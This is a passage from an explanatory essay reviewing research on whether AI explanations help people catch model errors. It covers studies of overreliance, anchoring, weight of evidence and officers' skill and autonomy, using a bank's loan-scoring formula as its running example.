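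Phrases that a researcher picked by hand did no better than LIME's, but on beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people who saw them called the system's help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A bank that wants to show confidence instead should first check that it matches how often the model is right, as Bansal and colleagues did, because with neural networks it often doesn't.

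Readable weights can also cause problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a weighted-sum model. In the main experiments, some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions, and the model used either two factors or eight. Everyone got the same prediction for almost every flat, so differences in people's answers came from the presentation.

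In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model without weights, although following it would have improved their estimates. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices divided by ten and got the same result.

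The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers distracts people from oddities in the case. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model than those who didn't. Among those who were warned, seeing the weights made no significant difference. Anna's formula needs similar warnings. An applicant with an income of 200,000, a debt share of 90 per cent and a job he started this week scores −2 + 10 − 5.4 = 2.6, which gives him a 93 per cent chance of approval. An officer who is busy reading the weights could miss how strange the case is.

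Those participants were members of the public, but professionals can miss a model's faults too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. A standard model's advice raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model's advice lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

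The improvement from explanations with the biased model was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful effect is still possible. But according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell by about nine points with these explanations on the screen.

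### When explanations reduce overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people skip an explanation when checking it is as much work as solving the problem themselves. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

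The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following them through the maze is tedious. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

Participants also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct answer instead of one cent. This makes sense because the AI was wrong on one maze in four in this experiment, so always accepting its answer meant losing the bonus on those mazes. Finding the right exit every time would have earned an average of 12.5 cents more per maze at the higher rate, but only a quarter of a cent more at the lower one.

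The highlighted routes helped because people could use them to prove an answer wrong. "Debt lowered the score by 1.8" may accurately describe Anna's formula, but an officer can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay. The bank can make its explanations easier to check, as the maze routes were, by linking each factor to the document it came from. An officer could then immediately spot wrong inputs, such as a debt share of 10 per cent that the program had read as 30, but not wrong weights.

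The wider evidence is also discouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. Where people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

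One experiment in the review shows the pattern well because it used the same design for different tasks. An AI that was right 73 per cent of the time helped people identify fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better if they had followed its advice every time. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the advice. If they are right, an explanation can't help an officer much if the officer can't already judge who will repay.

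Newer studies give broadly similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine the results of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Explanations would also produce larger gains if they only persuaded people to accept more advice from a system that is usually right. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments on crowd workers, like Bansal and colleagues', may understate how much professionals would gain.

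*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or a second look.

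The bank can check whether officers take in its explanations by scrambling some of them on old applications. If officers accept recommendations just as readily with scrambled explanations, they aren't using the real ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors' contributions to an insulin dose and showed clinicians the result without telling them it had been shuffled.

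### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks it is a mistake to give people an answer and then defend it. A readable model doesn't avoid this, because an officer who can see every weight still gets one recommendation and has to work out for herself what can be said for the alternative. Miller compares such a system to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what the right decision is and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants programs to work like Prudence, ruling out the unlikely options, showing evidence on both sides of any option the user wants to consider, and usually leaving out the recommendation.

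Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible conditions as plausible. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, the program shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The evidence against a diagnosis is important. In a study Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about all of them did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong.

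Such a program needs a way to measure evidence. One is the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e is usually

ln [P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false)]

Suppose 60 per cent of people who repay have been in their job for over five years, compared with 30 per cent of those who default. More than five years in the job then counts ln 2, or 0.69, in favour of repayment. If 10 per cent of repayers and 40 per cent of defaulters have missed a payment before, a missed payment counts ln 0.25, or −1.39. The officer would see both numbers but no recommendation.

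But a loan has only two options, so evidence against approving is evidence for refusing. Anna's formula with its total hidden would give the officer much the same display, and she could easily add up the numbers to recover the recommendation. The proposal is more useful when there are several options. For example, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to photographs of skin lesions.

Two experiments on Miller's proposal had conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people decided more accurately with weights of evidence than with a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also relied less on the program, but rejected good advice slightly more often than people who got recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions and little engagement with the evidence.

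Miller had foreseen that risk, since people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well. He is an author of the favourable test, so the idea needs more trials by people without a stake in it. He limits the idea to infrequent, important decisions that leave time to think, so it suits a transplant team better than a bank with hundreds of applications a week.

### Order and form of the advice

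A simpler change is to ask officers for their own judgement before they see the program's. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they knew a model existed. When they later revised their estimates, those who saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the overpriced flats. This experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so asking first may not explain the result.

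There is good reason to expect order to matter, though, because a number people have just seen tends to pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. The first experiment included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. People who had the model's help made larger errors on this flat than people with no model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring was the cause.

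A first estimate also lets the bank measure how far advice moves people:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If an officer puts the chance of repayment at 60 per cent, the program estimates 80 and she settles on 70, the weight she gave the program's advice is 0.5. The bank wants this weight to be high when the advice is good and low when it is bad. In the third experiment, the weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the simple, readable model and people who saw the complicated, hidden one.

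Asking users for their own decision first takes time, and people dislike it. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on ways of making people think before they accept advice, including asking for their decision first. These methods slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the methods also made people accept good advice less often. The bank already hides the recommendation on a random tenth of applications to get fresh training data, and it could start by asking first on those.

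The program for newborns shows what share of the experts would recommend surgery, rather than giving a verdict. This tells a doctor whether the experts are split or nearly unanimous, which a recommendation alone would hide. But the doctor may also anchor on the number, and she may find it harder to disagree with 95 per cent of her colleagues than with a computer. None of the experiments above tested the effect of showing such a share. A fair test would show the share to one group of doctors and give another group the same prediction as a plain recommendation. Because nobody knows the right answers for these babies, the test could measure how often doctors still stand by their decisions a month later, rather than how accurate those decisions were.

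Officers may also want to adjust the program's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can review its predictions and perhaps change them. In their own study, people's estimates were less accurate than the model's on ordinary flats but more accurate on the overpriced real one. This suggests that officers should change an answer when they can name something unusual or missing, such as a letter confirming that the applicant has cleared a debt. The bank can later check whether the changed decisions turned out better. Letting each officer change the weights would be a bad idea, because an applicant's chances would then depend on which officer handled the form.

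Dividing the work may be more promising than improving the advice. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, even relative to the better of the two alone. This finding is exploratory too, and the 2024 review included only three such experiments. At the bank, the program could extract debts from bank statements while the officer judged the applicant's letter.

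### Skill and autonomy

Bansal and colleagues' participants worked for about 15 minutes, and most of Vasconcelos and colleagues' for about 20. Experiments this short can't show what happens to an officer who uses a program every day for years. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or retaining skills.

A person and an AI together did best where the person was the stronger of the two. If an officer loses her skill through lack of practice, she may also lose her ability to spot the program's mistakes, and her corrections could start to make its decisions worse.

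The bank can check whether officers' skills are declining by having them judge old applications with known outcomes, without the program, twice a year. It will need many applications. If an officer is right on 80 per cent of 400 applications one year and 75 per cent of another 400 the next, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so the fall could be chance. Pooling results across officers would give a clearer answer. Including a group of officers who never use the program would show whether skills were declining for some other reason.

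Users may also feel that the decisions are no longer theirs. Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, studied this among users of BAIT, the system behind the newborn model. Yildiz considers people morally autonomous only if they have both the responsibility and the authority to morally supervise the situation and the system. In a survey at a consulting company and two hospitals, users mostly felt autonomous when using BAIT, but their ratings of how important autonomy was were higher than their ratings of how autonomous they felt. Too few people answered to validate the questionnaire. The study was a master's thesis done with Councyl, which sells BAIT, and one of the supervisors was from Councyl.

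A survey like this measures how autonomous people feel, which may differ from how they behave. An officer who accepts 14 of 20 wrong recommendations may still believe that she made every decision herself. The bank should compare her answers with her record of overruling bad advice, and check that she has the authority to overrule it. If she can agree with one click but needs a manager's signature to disagree, she is responsible for decisions that she lacks the authority to change.
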